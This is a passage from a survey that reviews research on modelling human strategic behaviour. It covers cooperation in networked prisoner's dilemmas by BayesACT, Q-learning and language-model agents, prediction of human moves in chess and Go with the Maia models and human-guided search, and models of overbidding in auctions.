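| Agents that cooperate more earn less (share of settings) | 100% | 74.1% | 30.3% |
| More cooperation after cooperating (share of settings) | 100% | 4% | 100% |
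| More cooperation near cooperators (share of settings) | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Player types in human proportions (share of settings) | 100% with no search time | 0% | 3% |

BayesACT reproduced human patterns much better than the imitators overall, but it did not reproduce the decline in cooperation. Where its cooperation rate fell at all, it typically fell by less than 5%. The imitators usually all ended up defecting within a few rounds, though they sometimes moved towards high cooperation instead.

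Jung and Hoey say in their abstract that BayesACT replicates four of the five regularities, and that moody conditional cooperation appears in "over 2/3" of cases. The only matching figure in their results is for one survey-fitted version, which cooperated more near cooperators in six of nine settings. But in none of the nine was that version more likely to cooperate after it had cooperated itself, so it never showed the full pattern. The default version with no search time came closest, showing both parts of the pattern in four of nine settings. A fairer count is three regularities for the best version, plus a fourth in fewer than half of its settings.

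Even those three may reveal little about affect control theory, because the agents barely responded to their neighbours. In one setting, the default version with no search time cooperated 50.5% of the time when most neighbours had just cooperated and 49.1% when most had defected. Agents that ignore their neighbours will cooperate equally often on any network. The payoffs alone will also make them earn less when they cooperate. Under the third payoff table, defecting always adds one point per neighbour, so with an average of 5.14 neighbours it should add about that many points per round. Across the six versions of BayesACT, defecting actually added between 4.8 and 5.4 points.

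The "moody" half of the fourth regularity can arise in the same way. Suppose half the agents cooperate 80% of the time and half 20%, whatever has happened before. Across the population, agents then cooperate 68% of the time after cooperating and 32% of the time after defecting, because most past cooperators belong to the first group. In the setting just described, the BayesACT figures were 68.5% and 31.3%. A population of agents that cooperate at random, each at its own fixed rate, would therefore pass and fail much the same tests as default BayesACT if the rates were suitably spread. Jung and Hoey suggest that letting the agents revise their opinions of opponents faster might produce both a stronger response to neighbours and a decline in cooperation, but they did not test this.

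The agents fitted to survey ratings, a more direct measure of people's feelings, were less human-like than the default agents in two ways. They showed almost no moodiness, and they did not divide into the human player types. With one payoff table and network, 99% of these agents with the longest search time fell into the middle group. Jung and Hoey attribute the lack of moodiness to the survey ratings of cooperating and defecting, which are less than half as far apart as the default ratings.

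### Fitting a whole population

Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, fitted agents to human moves in the Junior High Game, where players try to become popular. Each round, players decide how many tokens to keep, give to others or use to attack others. Gifts from popular players are worth more, kept tokens protect against attacks, and alliances form and break up.

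Skaggs and Crandall compared two models of behaviour. One returns whatever other players did to it in the previous round. The other has thirty adjustable parameters and sorts players into groups, chooses a group to support and allocates tokens accordingly. They fitted each model in two ways, using 335 records of individual people's games. One way was to search for the single set of parameters that best described average play, and the other was to evolve a pool of a hundred sets to represent the variety among players.

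They then compared simulated societies with 15 human games they had held back, using eleven measures such as inequality, reciprocity and polarisation. The group-based model fitted to the variety of players was closest, at a distance of 3.4, and its difference from the human games was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.486). With only 15 games, that is weak evidence that the two are the same. When fitted to average play, the same model was at a distance of 9.2, further than similar agents that had evolved in simulation without any human data (7.1). The agents fitted to average play gave away most of their tokens, which made their societies richer and more equal than human ones.

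The best agents still changed their behaviour too little from round to round. Skaggs and Crandall also had eight experienced players play games with four people and four agents each. The players correctly identified the others as human or machine 56.7% of the time, slightly below the 57.1% they would have scored by answering "machine" every time. A larger group might have noticed differences, especially since these people used 15% of their tokens to attack and the agents only 5%.

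### Q-learning cooperates less, and differently

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with agents that learn only from rewards. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action *a* in each situation *s*. In their main version, the situation is just what both players did in the previous round. After receiving payoff π and reaching situation *s′*, the algorithm updates one entry:

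new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (π + δ × the highest *Q* in *s′*).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future payoffs. In the human experiments, δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Two players who defected got 25 points each, a lone defector got 50, and a lone cooperator got 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. Combining these three rewards with four values of δ made twelve versions of the game. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms on each version and compared the results with existing human data and new experiments with 240 participants.

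People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated 59.6% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. Algorithms that explored much more during training cooperated more than people in two versions, where δ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48, but only by two to four percentage points.

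Both people and algorithms generally cooperated more as the reward or δ increased, but they used different strategies. When conditions favoured cooperation, 83–95% of people used variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects. Many algorithms instead learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. When two such algorithms play each other, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Someone who always defected against one of them would alternate between receiving 50 and 25 points.

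These habits depended on training with a fixed partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched algorithms within groups of ten, as in the human experiments, the alternating strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main way of cooperating, but cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable versions. Making the training more like the experiment therefore brought the algorithms' strategies closer to people's but moved their cooperation rates further away.

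### Language models

Language models are trained on human writing, and researchers use them in place of experimental participants, voters and bidders. Early models were poor substitutes in the prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pretend to be human and placed them in the ring experiment described earlier. When the benefit from cooperating was high, people cooperated more with two fixed neighbours than with changing partners, but GPT-4 cooperated less. In larger rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, regardless of the payoffs or number of neighbours.

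Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a human experiment that used the Madrid payoffs on a grid of 625 players and an irregular network of 604. They called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise. The nine open-weight models they tried cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because it came closest to people on the grid, so selection explains part of the match there. This model reproduced the early fall in cooperation that BayesACT missed, and its cooperation was similar on both networks.

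The match was much weaker for individual players. On the grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17 for people and 0.07 for the model. On the irregular network, a simulation in which everyone flipped the same biased coin reproduced the distribution of human cooperation rates better than the language model did. The model also responded to its neighbours differently from people. After a player on the grid had cooperated, the model's chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by about 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this error but did not remove it.

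In games that reward thinking ahead, newer models tend to reason further than people do. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov of a game in which the winner is whoever guesses closest to a fraction of the average guess. In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. When the target was half the average, people guessed about 27 on average, so the winning number among them would be about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 12.72 on average, close to the best response to people, while Llama 4 Maverick guessed 2, which is closer to equilibrium and would usually lose. Neither model imitated people well. In the Llama family, small models guessed as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed much closer to 0, so greater capability made them less human-like.

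*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to find short programs describing how people and models played. The programs for frontier models showed more sophisticated strategic thinking than those for people.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) proposes that language models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games and so lack the errors people make when they work out a move for themselves. This explanation fits the guessing game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution to a single round is to defect. Teo's list of fifteen comparisons, compiled partly from abstracts and search extracts, includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people in a single round. Researchers also can't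 correct for this by subtracting a consistent bias towards cooperation, because the Llama model on the grid cooperated less than people did.

### Sufficient mechanisms and untested reactions

A simulation that reproduces a human pattern shows that the agents' decision rule is sufficient to produce it, though other rules may be too. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) obtained moody conditional cooperation from agents that learn by simple reinforcement and have no feelings about generous or stingy players. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) found support for this explanation in data from human players. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) showed that a similar model also roughly explains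 when fixed networks increase cooperation and when they do not.

A simulation that fails to reproduce human patterns can be more decisive evidence than one that succeeds, but only for the conditions it represents. The collapse of Jung and Hoey's imitators suggests that people in those experiments were not simply copying their neighbours. But *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports an experiment on small grids in which people who could see their neighbours' earnings did imitate the more successful ones.

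No people played in Jung and Hoey's networks, but an earlier experiment with a two-player version of BayesACT gives some evidence of how people respond to such an agent. In *Grounding Social Interaction with Affective Intelligence* (Jung, Hoey and colleagues, 2016), 70 students played 360 games of 12 to 18 rounds against each other or one of three programs. The students were told that all their opponents were human, so the results don't show how they would treat an opponent they knew was a machine.

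From the tenth round on, the students cooperated 54% of the time with BayesACT and 56% with each other, so they responded to it much as they did to a person. They also took advantage of it late in the game, when it was still cooperating 69% of the time. They cooperated 81% of the time with tit-for-tat, which played less like a person. The two players together earned about 55 points per game when one was tit-for-tat, 49 when one was BayesACT, and 50 when both were human. The students earned about the same against either program, but tit-for-tat earned nearly five points more than BayesACT.

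## Records of play: predicting human moves in chess and Go

Records of real games let researchers give a model the position a person faced and check whether it picks the move that person played. This is a stricter test than checking whether a simulation reproduces how often people cooperate, because a simulation can match that rate without predicting what any one person will do next.

Most research on predicting human moves uses chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) gives three reasons. Programs had clearly overtaken the best human players by 2005, so a lack of skill doesn't limit how well a program can imitate anyone. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, and chess sites record every position, the move the player chose and how long they took. The players range from beginners to the world champion, and each has a skill rating.

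In the Elo rating system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In the Elo rating system, players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and they gain more for beating a stronger opponent. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point advantage gives 0.91. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2 and gives each player a separate rating for each speed of game. In 2020 the average Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

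### What counts as a match

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made nine test sets, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each set contained 10,000 games in which both players were in that band. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the human players' moves in each set.

As in the Maia-3 test described earlier, each set excluded the opening (here the first five moves by each side) and moves made with less than thirty seconds left. It also excluded games that start with a minute or less per player, in which people often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

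The measure counts only exact matches. In the position from the first section, seventy players in a hundred recapture with a pawn, twenty recapture with a knight and ten miss the capture. A model given only the position can score at most 70% there, by predicting the pawn capture. People agree much more or much less in other positions, so a model's accuracy depends on the positions in the test, and only scores on the same test set are comparable. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves on the test set described in the first section. On a different sample of Lichess games it matches 54.8%, according to *Nova*, a forum post by the developer of a rival model of that name.

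### Maia: one network for each rating band

Chess sites usually offer opponents of human strength by weakening a strong engine, for example by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. A weakened engine may lose as often as a weak player, but it makes different mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen versions of Stockfish with limited lookahead. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and even the weakest predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. For players of almost any level, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions.

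Leela, an engine that learns by self-play, did somewhat better. Its weaker versions came from earlier stages of training, and its best version matched 46% of moves. But no version predicted players of one level much better than players of other levels.

Maia has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns by behaviour cloning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from a single rating band. Each network was most accurate for players near its own band and less accurate for players further above or below it. The networks' peak accuracies ranged from 50.8% for the 1100 network to 52.9% for the 1900 network.

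Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues announced their engine on Lichess in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, which reports that Maia matches up to 53% of human moves, compared with around 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. This compares Maia's best result with more typical results for the other two. On the test set of 1900-rated players, where the best version of each program had its highest score, Maia matched 52.9% of moves, Leela 46.0% and Stockfish 41.1%, so Maia's lead over Leela was about seven percentage points rather than ten.

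CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, interprets the separate peaks as evidence that each skill level has its own style. If weaker players simply played good moves with more random blunders mixed in, no model could have learned what is typical of an 1100-rated player, because random blunders are unpredictable. The styles still overlap a good deal, since the 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65% of positions.

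Most of the networks best predicted the moves of players rated slightly higher than those they were trained on. This is probably because a network's top choice is the most popular move among many players, so it leaves out mistakes that only a few of them make.

### Maia-2: do predictions change smoothly with skill?

The nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions can vary erratically from one rating level to the next. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the 1100 network predicted the mating move but the 1700 network did not. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. In the same puzzle, the probability it gave to the mating move rose steadily from 22% for a player rated 1100 to 45% for one rated 1900.

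Tang and colleagues then tested for this pattern across 100,000 positions, counting those where the predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating. It did so in about 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. The right figure is hard to determine, because a beginner may stumble on a good move that a more experienced player rejects for a plausible but mistaken reason. Tang and colleagues chose not to force the predictions to rise with skill, since doing so might hide real differences between levels.

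In a single network given both players' ratings, changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%.

Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single network from the original Maia. This comparison overstates the gain, because each of the original networks was meant for only one level of player. If the most accurate of the three networks that Tang and colleagues tested is used for each group, the original Maia's average rises to 52.4%, and Maia-2's gain falls from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8.

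### Maia-3: squares, ratings and history

Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes its input as a series of units called tokens and uses "attention" to determine how much each token draws on each of the others. In Maia-3, each of the board's 64 squares is a token that encodes what is on the square now and what was there in the seven previous positions.

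Transformers for text often give more weight to tokens that are close together. This works poorly for chess because a bishop in one corner can attack a king in the opposite corner. *Chessformer* therefore adds a component that uses the whole position to adjust how strongly each square attends to every other. The network's output also matches the structure of a chess move, with a score for each pair of starting and destination squares.

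Every token also includes two lists of 128 numbers, one for each player's rating. The network learns one list for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, then mixes them in proportion to the player's rating. For a rating of 1500, the mix is 70% of the first list and 30% of the second. This lets Maia-3 represent any rating without dividing players into bands. Maia Chess, the project's website, offers opponents rated from 600 to 2600.

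*Chessformer* compares the three generations with other models, including Allie, on the same test set of blitz games, in which each player starts with three to eight minutes. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
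| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, middle version | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison puts Maia-2 at a disadvantage. It learned only from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and Tang and colleagues point out that a Lichess player rated 1800 in rapid is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. Maia-3 learned from blitz games. This mismatch probably accounts for some of the five-point gap between them.

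Earlier positions in a game also help predict a player's next move. Apart from a few details such as castling rights, the best move in chess depends only on the current position, so Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2, assuming they would matter little. *Chessformer* tested this assumption with the smallest version of Maia-3. The model matched 54.0% of human moves without history and 55.4% with seven earlier positions. Going back 31 positions didn't improve on that. People follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal something about how they play. History helped most with low-rated players, while a larger network helped most with high-rated ones.

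### A little search improves the match

Strong engines search through possible continuations before choosing a move, rather than playing the network's initial choice. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by five to ten percentage points, so they left search out. Jacob and colleagues later found that search can make predictions more accurate if it stays close enough to human play.

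They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and keeps a running estimate of how good each move is. At each position along the line, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + *c* × τ(*a*) × √N / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here Q(*a*) is the average result after move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the human model's probability for that move. N is the number of visits to the position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of those visits in which the search tried *a*. After the search, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

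If every move looked equally good, the visits would be roughly proportional to the human probabilities. A move that looks better gets extra visits. The number *c* determines how much better a move has to look before the search favors it over moves that humans play more often, so it works much like the theory section's penalty for departing from human play.

Jacob and colleagues ran fifty iterations of this search per move. In chess they used Maia's 1900 network to predict the moves of players in the 1900 rating band. In Go they trained a network on professional games up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. They also had each program play a thousand games against the same network without search.

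| Value of *c* | Chess: moves matched | Chess: score against no search | Go: moves matched | Go: score against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As *c* falls to 2, the programs become both stronger and more human-like. Below 2, they keep getting stronger but match fewer human moves. This probably also explains the earlier failure, since a search that gives human habits too little weight can noticeably reduce accuracy at predicting human moves. With *c* at 0.5, the 1100 network's accuracy dropped from 51.1% to 47.4%.

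Some search helps predict human moves because people search too. The best search setting raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for 1100-rated players and by 1.1 for 1900-rated players, who presumably calculate further ahead. For the 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes per player plus fifteen seconds per move.

A strong program without a model of human play is much less useful for predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play. The versions ranged from strong amateur to superhuman, but matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves. KataGo's developers later released a network that imitates people. According to *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025), this network covers all skill levels, as Maia-2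 does, and takes account of both players' ranks and the date of the game.

### Why imitators of strong players fall short

Maia's 1900 network predicts the moves of 1900-rated players better than any engine of its time, but it plays hundreds of rating points below them. Jacob and colleagues found that it matched players with that rating only in bullet games, which leave people almost no time to calculate. In Go, networks trained on the games of top professionals reached only a middling expert level on public servers.

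Copying many people at once can make an agent stronger or weaker than the people it copies. It removes individual mistakes, because the most popular move is often better than the move a typical player makes. This is why the weakest Maia networks, when they always choose their most likely move, play better than the people whose games they were trained on. But a network without search has to predict a strong player's moves without doing the calculation behind them. This weakens it only a little when it copies beginners, who calculate little, and more when it copies stronger players.

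Move-matching accuracy changes little when an imitator makes game-losing mistakes more often than the player it imitates. Suppose a strong player makes such a mistake on one move in a hundred and the imitator on two in a hundred. Over forty moves, the player has a 33% chance of making at least one, and the imitator has a 55% chance. The extra mistakes affect only 1% of positions, so they can lower move-matching accuracy by at most one percentage point.

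Search closes at least part of the gap, as the scores in the table show. Jacob and colleagues did not have their programs play people, so it is unclear whether the improved 1900 network plays like a 1900-rated player over a whole game.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) instead keeps the model of human habits separate from the calculation. Stockfish evaluates the sixteen moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small additional network learns to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of matched moves from 60.1% to 66.1%.

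At ratings between 2500 and 2800, the system hardly improved on Maia-3, but it made most of its predictions there without Stockfish evaluations. Below 2800, Carlson supplied these evaluations only for rapid games, which make up about 6% of the data above 2500. The small improvement therefore doesn't show that calculation matters less in this range.

The result above 3000 also depends on who the players were. Official bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least three quarters of the data at that level, and Carlson removed them. Predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players. The improvement was largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, which Carlson takes as a sign of human calculation. Players secretly consulting an engine would produce the same pattern, so the finding relies on Lichess having caught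 most of them.

### Individual players and their blunders

Two players with the same rating can have quite different habits, so a model of one player might predict that player's moves better than a model of everyone at that level. Carlson recounts that an earlier version of Maia became four to five percentage points more accurate when its developers trained it further on a single player's games. This improvement required at least 5,000 games. With 1,000, the personal model was often worse than the general one.

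*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the number of games needed from an unfamiliar player to about twenty. Its method first finds which of a fixed set of well-documented players the new player most resembles, then adjusts that player's model to fit the new player's own moves. Carlson's system also learns a short description of each player's style, but among players rated above 3000 this improved move prediction by only 0.2 percentage points in blitz.

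Mistakes are harder to predict than good moves, but many are not random. CSSLab reports that when people make a terrible move, such as leaving their queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab suggests using these predictions in teaching, because a predictable mistake is probably a habit that the player can work on.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least ten percentage points of winning chances in one move. It was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone and 71.7% when it was also given information such as the players' ratings, the clock times and an engine's evaluation. Half the moves in this test were blunders, so guessing would have scored 50%.

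The network would give less reliable warnings in real games, where blunders are rarer. If one move in twenty were a blunder and the network were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, about 88% of its warnings would be false alarms.

### What the match rate leaves out

Even a perfect model would predict well under 100% of human moves, because people are inconsistent. CSSLab notes that the same person might choose a different move on seeing the same position again. *Chessformer* suggests that accuracy for weak and intermediate players levels off at around 50% for this reason, and that most of the remaining room for improvement is in predicting the strongest players. The limit is difficult to measure because most positions occur only once. It also depends on the information the model has. In the recapture example, a model that could use earlier moves to identify players who tend to miss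 captures could score more than 70%.

An agent that always plays the most likely human move can match many recorded moves and still play unlike a person. Suppose that in some position people make a capture 70% of the time and play two other moves 20% and 10% of the time. The agent always captures, so it matches the recorded move 70% of the time but never misses the capture as people do. An agent that draws its moves from the human probabilities misses the capture as often as people do, but it scores lower, matching the recorded move only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time.

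Perplexity avoids this problem by using the probability the model gave to the move the person made. It is *e* raised to the average logarithmic penalty used in behaviour cloning. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 reduced perplexity to 4.07, from 4.67 for the best of the original Maia networks, a clearer improvement than its gain in accuracy. Jacob and colleagues' search also reduced the average penalty in both chess and Go, so it improved the probabilities overall as well as the top choice.

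*Nova* uses a third measure, the average probability a model gives to the move played. Its model narrowly beats Maia-3 on this measure, 42.5% to 42.1%, although Maia-3 is slightly ahead on top choices. However, the measure rewards overconfidence. In the recapture example, a model could raise its score from 54% to 70% by giving the pawn capture a probability of 1, even though three in ten people play something else.

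None of these measures covers timing, so a program that answers every move instantly gets the same score as one that hesitates where people do. The standard tests also leave out moves made in the last thirty seconds on a player's clock, when Marcus wants Chessbook-1 to start blundering.

They also don't show whether people benefit from a more accurate imitator. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, warns in Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years* that AI researchers often focus on accuracy and fail to check whether students learn anything.

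Tang and colleagues tested whether people enjoyed the games enough to want another. On Lichess, they randomly assigned people who challenged their bots to play either the original Maia or Maia-2. People asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time with the original and 41.2% with Maia-2. Both bots imitate human play, so the trial can't show whether people would rather play an imitator than a weakened engine.

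## Records of bids and votes: predicting people in auctions and elections

A chess record shows the whole position, and both players are known to want to win. An auction record shows what people bid but usually not what the item was worth to them, and a ballot shows which candidate someone chose but not how they felt about the others. To test a model of human bidding or voting, researchers therefore either assign values to participants in a laboratory or try to infer them from behaviour.

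### A first-price auction in numbers

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and the item is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to each of them. Bidding the full value leaves no profit, so each has to bid less and accept a lower chance of winning.

If the opponent bids half their value, their bids fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a bid of *b* wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* therefore expects a profit of 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is highest when *b* = *v*/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller can expect half of that, or 0.333.

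If people instead bid 65% of their value, the seller's expected revenue rises to 0.65 × 2/3 = 0.433. Against such a person, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/0.65, so the expected profit is *b*(*v* − *b*)/0.65, which is still highest at *b* = *v*/2. An agent that bids half its value earns 0.128 on average, and an imitator that bids 65% earns 0.117, so copying people costs the bidder about 9% of its profit.

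A human model doesn't help this bidder, because half its value is the best bid whether people bid 50%, 65% or 80% of theirs, but it helps the seller a lot. Suppose the seller could instead use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is then the best strategy whatever others do, and if everyone does so, expected revenue is the average of the lower value, which is again 0.333. In equilibrium, the seller therefore has no reason to prefer either format. But if people bid 65% of their value in the first-price auction and 8% above it in the second-price auction, the seller can expect 0.433 from the first-price auction and 0.36 from the second-price auction.

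Equilibrium play does well here partly because the other bidder cannot reject it, whereas people in a negotiation can refuse an offer. Kraus describes an equilibrium agent that negotiated with people over a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The agent never compromised, people became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement.

### Are high bids mistakes?

People often bid more than the equilibrium amount. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) describes this overbidding as widespread, though not universal, in experiments where each bidder has a private value for the item. One possible explanation is error, as in the quantal response model described earlier, where people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff.

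Random error alone doesn't explain why bids are too high rather than too low. In the example above, bidding 0.1 too much against a person costs the same as bidding 0.1 too little, about 0.015 on average, provided the bid stays below 0.65. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey therefore ran auctions in which overbidding and underbidding had different costs (*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, 2002). Participants overbid more in the version where overbidding cost less, as quantal response predicts. But they also overbid in the other version, so something else probably raised their bids.

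Risk aversion was the best candidate. A higher bid reduces the profit from winning but makes winning more likely, which appeals to a risk-averse bidder. Suppose a bidder values a profit of *x* at *x*^*r*, where *r* below 1 means risk aversion. Against an opponent who bids a fixed share of their value, a bidder with value *v* chooses the bid *b* that maximises *b*(*v* − *b*)^*r*, which is *v*/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 0.54, the bid is 65% of the value.

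Goeree and colleagues found that a model combining quantal response with risk aversion closely matched both the average bids and their spread. A model in which people enjoy winning fitted significantly worse. A third model, in which people misjudge probabilities, made almost the same predictions as risk aversion, so the bids can't show whether people were avoiding risk or misjudging probabilities.

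An agent that bids for a person should correct overbidding that comes from a misjudged probability. But if the person overbids because they prefer a smaller, more certain profit, an agent that bids half their value would serve them less well, even though it would earn them more money on average.

### Level-k reasoning

Equilibrium and quantal response models assume that bidders correctly anticipate how others behave, whereas level-k models assume only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and either bids at random or bids their full value. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on.

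In the worked example, bids from both kinds of level-0 player are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A level-1 player who bids *b* therefore wins with probability *b*, and maximises *b*(*v* − *b*) by bidding half their value. The best response to that is also to bid half, so everyone from level 1 upwards plays the equilibrium, and level-k reasoning can't explain overbidding in this auction.

Crawford and Iriberri used the bids from Goeree and colleagues' experiment, where the possible values were not evenly spread. The level-k model fitted these bids better than quantal response did, and its most detailed version classified 65% of participants as level-1 players who bid as if others were bidding at random. However, Crawford and Iriberri deliberately left risk aversion out of the comparison, although Goeree and colleagues had found that it greatly helped to explain the bids. The predicted bids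 of level-1 and equilibrium players also differed at only one possible value, in one of the two versions of the auction. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether people were reasoning in levels.

The level-k model has more to explain when an item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value, as with the right to drill for oil. The person with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Bidders who ignore this often pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A level-1 player thinks others are bidding at random, so they don't treat winning as a sign that their estimate was too high, and they often overpay. Crawford and Iriberri's model fitted two of three sets of such bids better than a rival model in which bidders partly ignore what winning implies.

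In *Going... going... wrong*, Rasooly (2021) designed auctions in which level-k and equilibrium bids would differ widely. In one, 84 Oxford students bid in pairs for items worth up to 100 points, and each bid had a 50% chance of being cancelled. A level-1 player should bid nothing, because a zero bid wins whenever only the opponent's bid is cancelled, and the extra chance of winning with a higher bid would not be worth the higher price. Level-2 players should then bid at most 1 point, and level-3 players at most 2.

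The students bid 46% of their value on average. Equilibrium predicted about 20%, which was far too low, but its typical error of 15.1 points was much smaller than the 21.3 points for a level-k model using the best-fitting level for each bid. Level-k was also less accurate than equilibrium in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids.

When Rasooly removed the limit of three levels, the best fit to the first-price bids put most people at level 32, which is hard to believe. People's estimated levels in the auctions were also unrelated to their levels in a number game known to encourage this kind of reasoning. Few participants mentioned guessing how others would bid when they explained their choices.

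A model can also combine error with limited reasoning. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* found that quantal response fit bids in a common-value auction better when level-k or similar beliefs were added. Extra parameters usually improve a fit, though, so good predictions for new auctions would be stronger evidence.

All of these studies used their models to explain or predict bids. None had a model bid against people.

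### Inferring what advertisers want

Search engine companies auction advertising space every time someone enters a query. Advertisers state how much they would pay for a click, and higher bids generally get more prominent positions. In the usual format, an advertiser pays roughly the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The company sees every bid but not what a click is worth to the advertiser.

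Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer these values without assuming an equilibrium. They assumed only that advertisers learn well enough that they would have gained little by keeping to any one fixed bid.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 and gets ten clicks at 50 cents each. Bidding $2 would have brought twenty clicks at $1 each, and bidding 50 cents would have brought four at 25 cents each. If a click is worth *v* dollars, the advertiser earned 10*v* − 5, compared with 20*v* − 20 from the higher bid and 4*v* − 1 from the lower one. The advertiser has no regret about the $1 bid only if a click is worth between 67 cents and $1.50. Allowing for some regret widens this range.

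Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of bids from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They estimated that advertisers typically bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. Microsoft didn't know the true values, so nobody could check these estimates. The researchers had also picked accounts that changed their bids often and were therefore likely to use bidding software, so the results may reflect the behavior of algorithms more than that of people.

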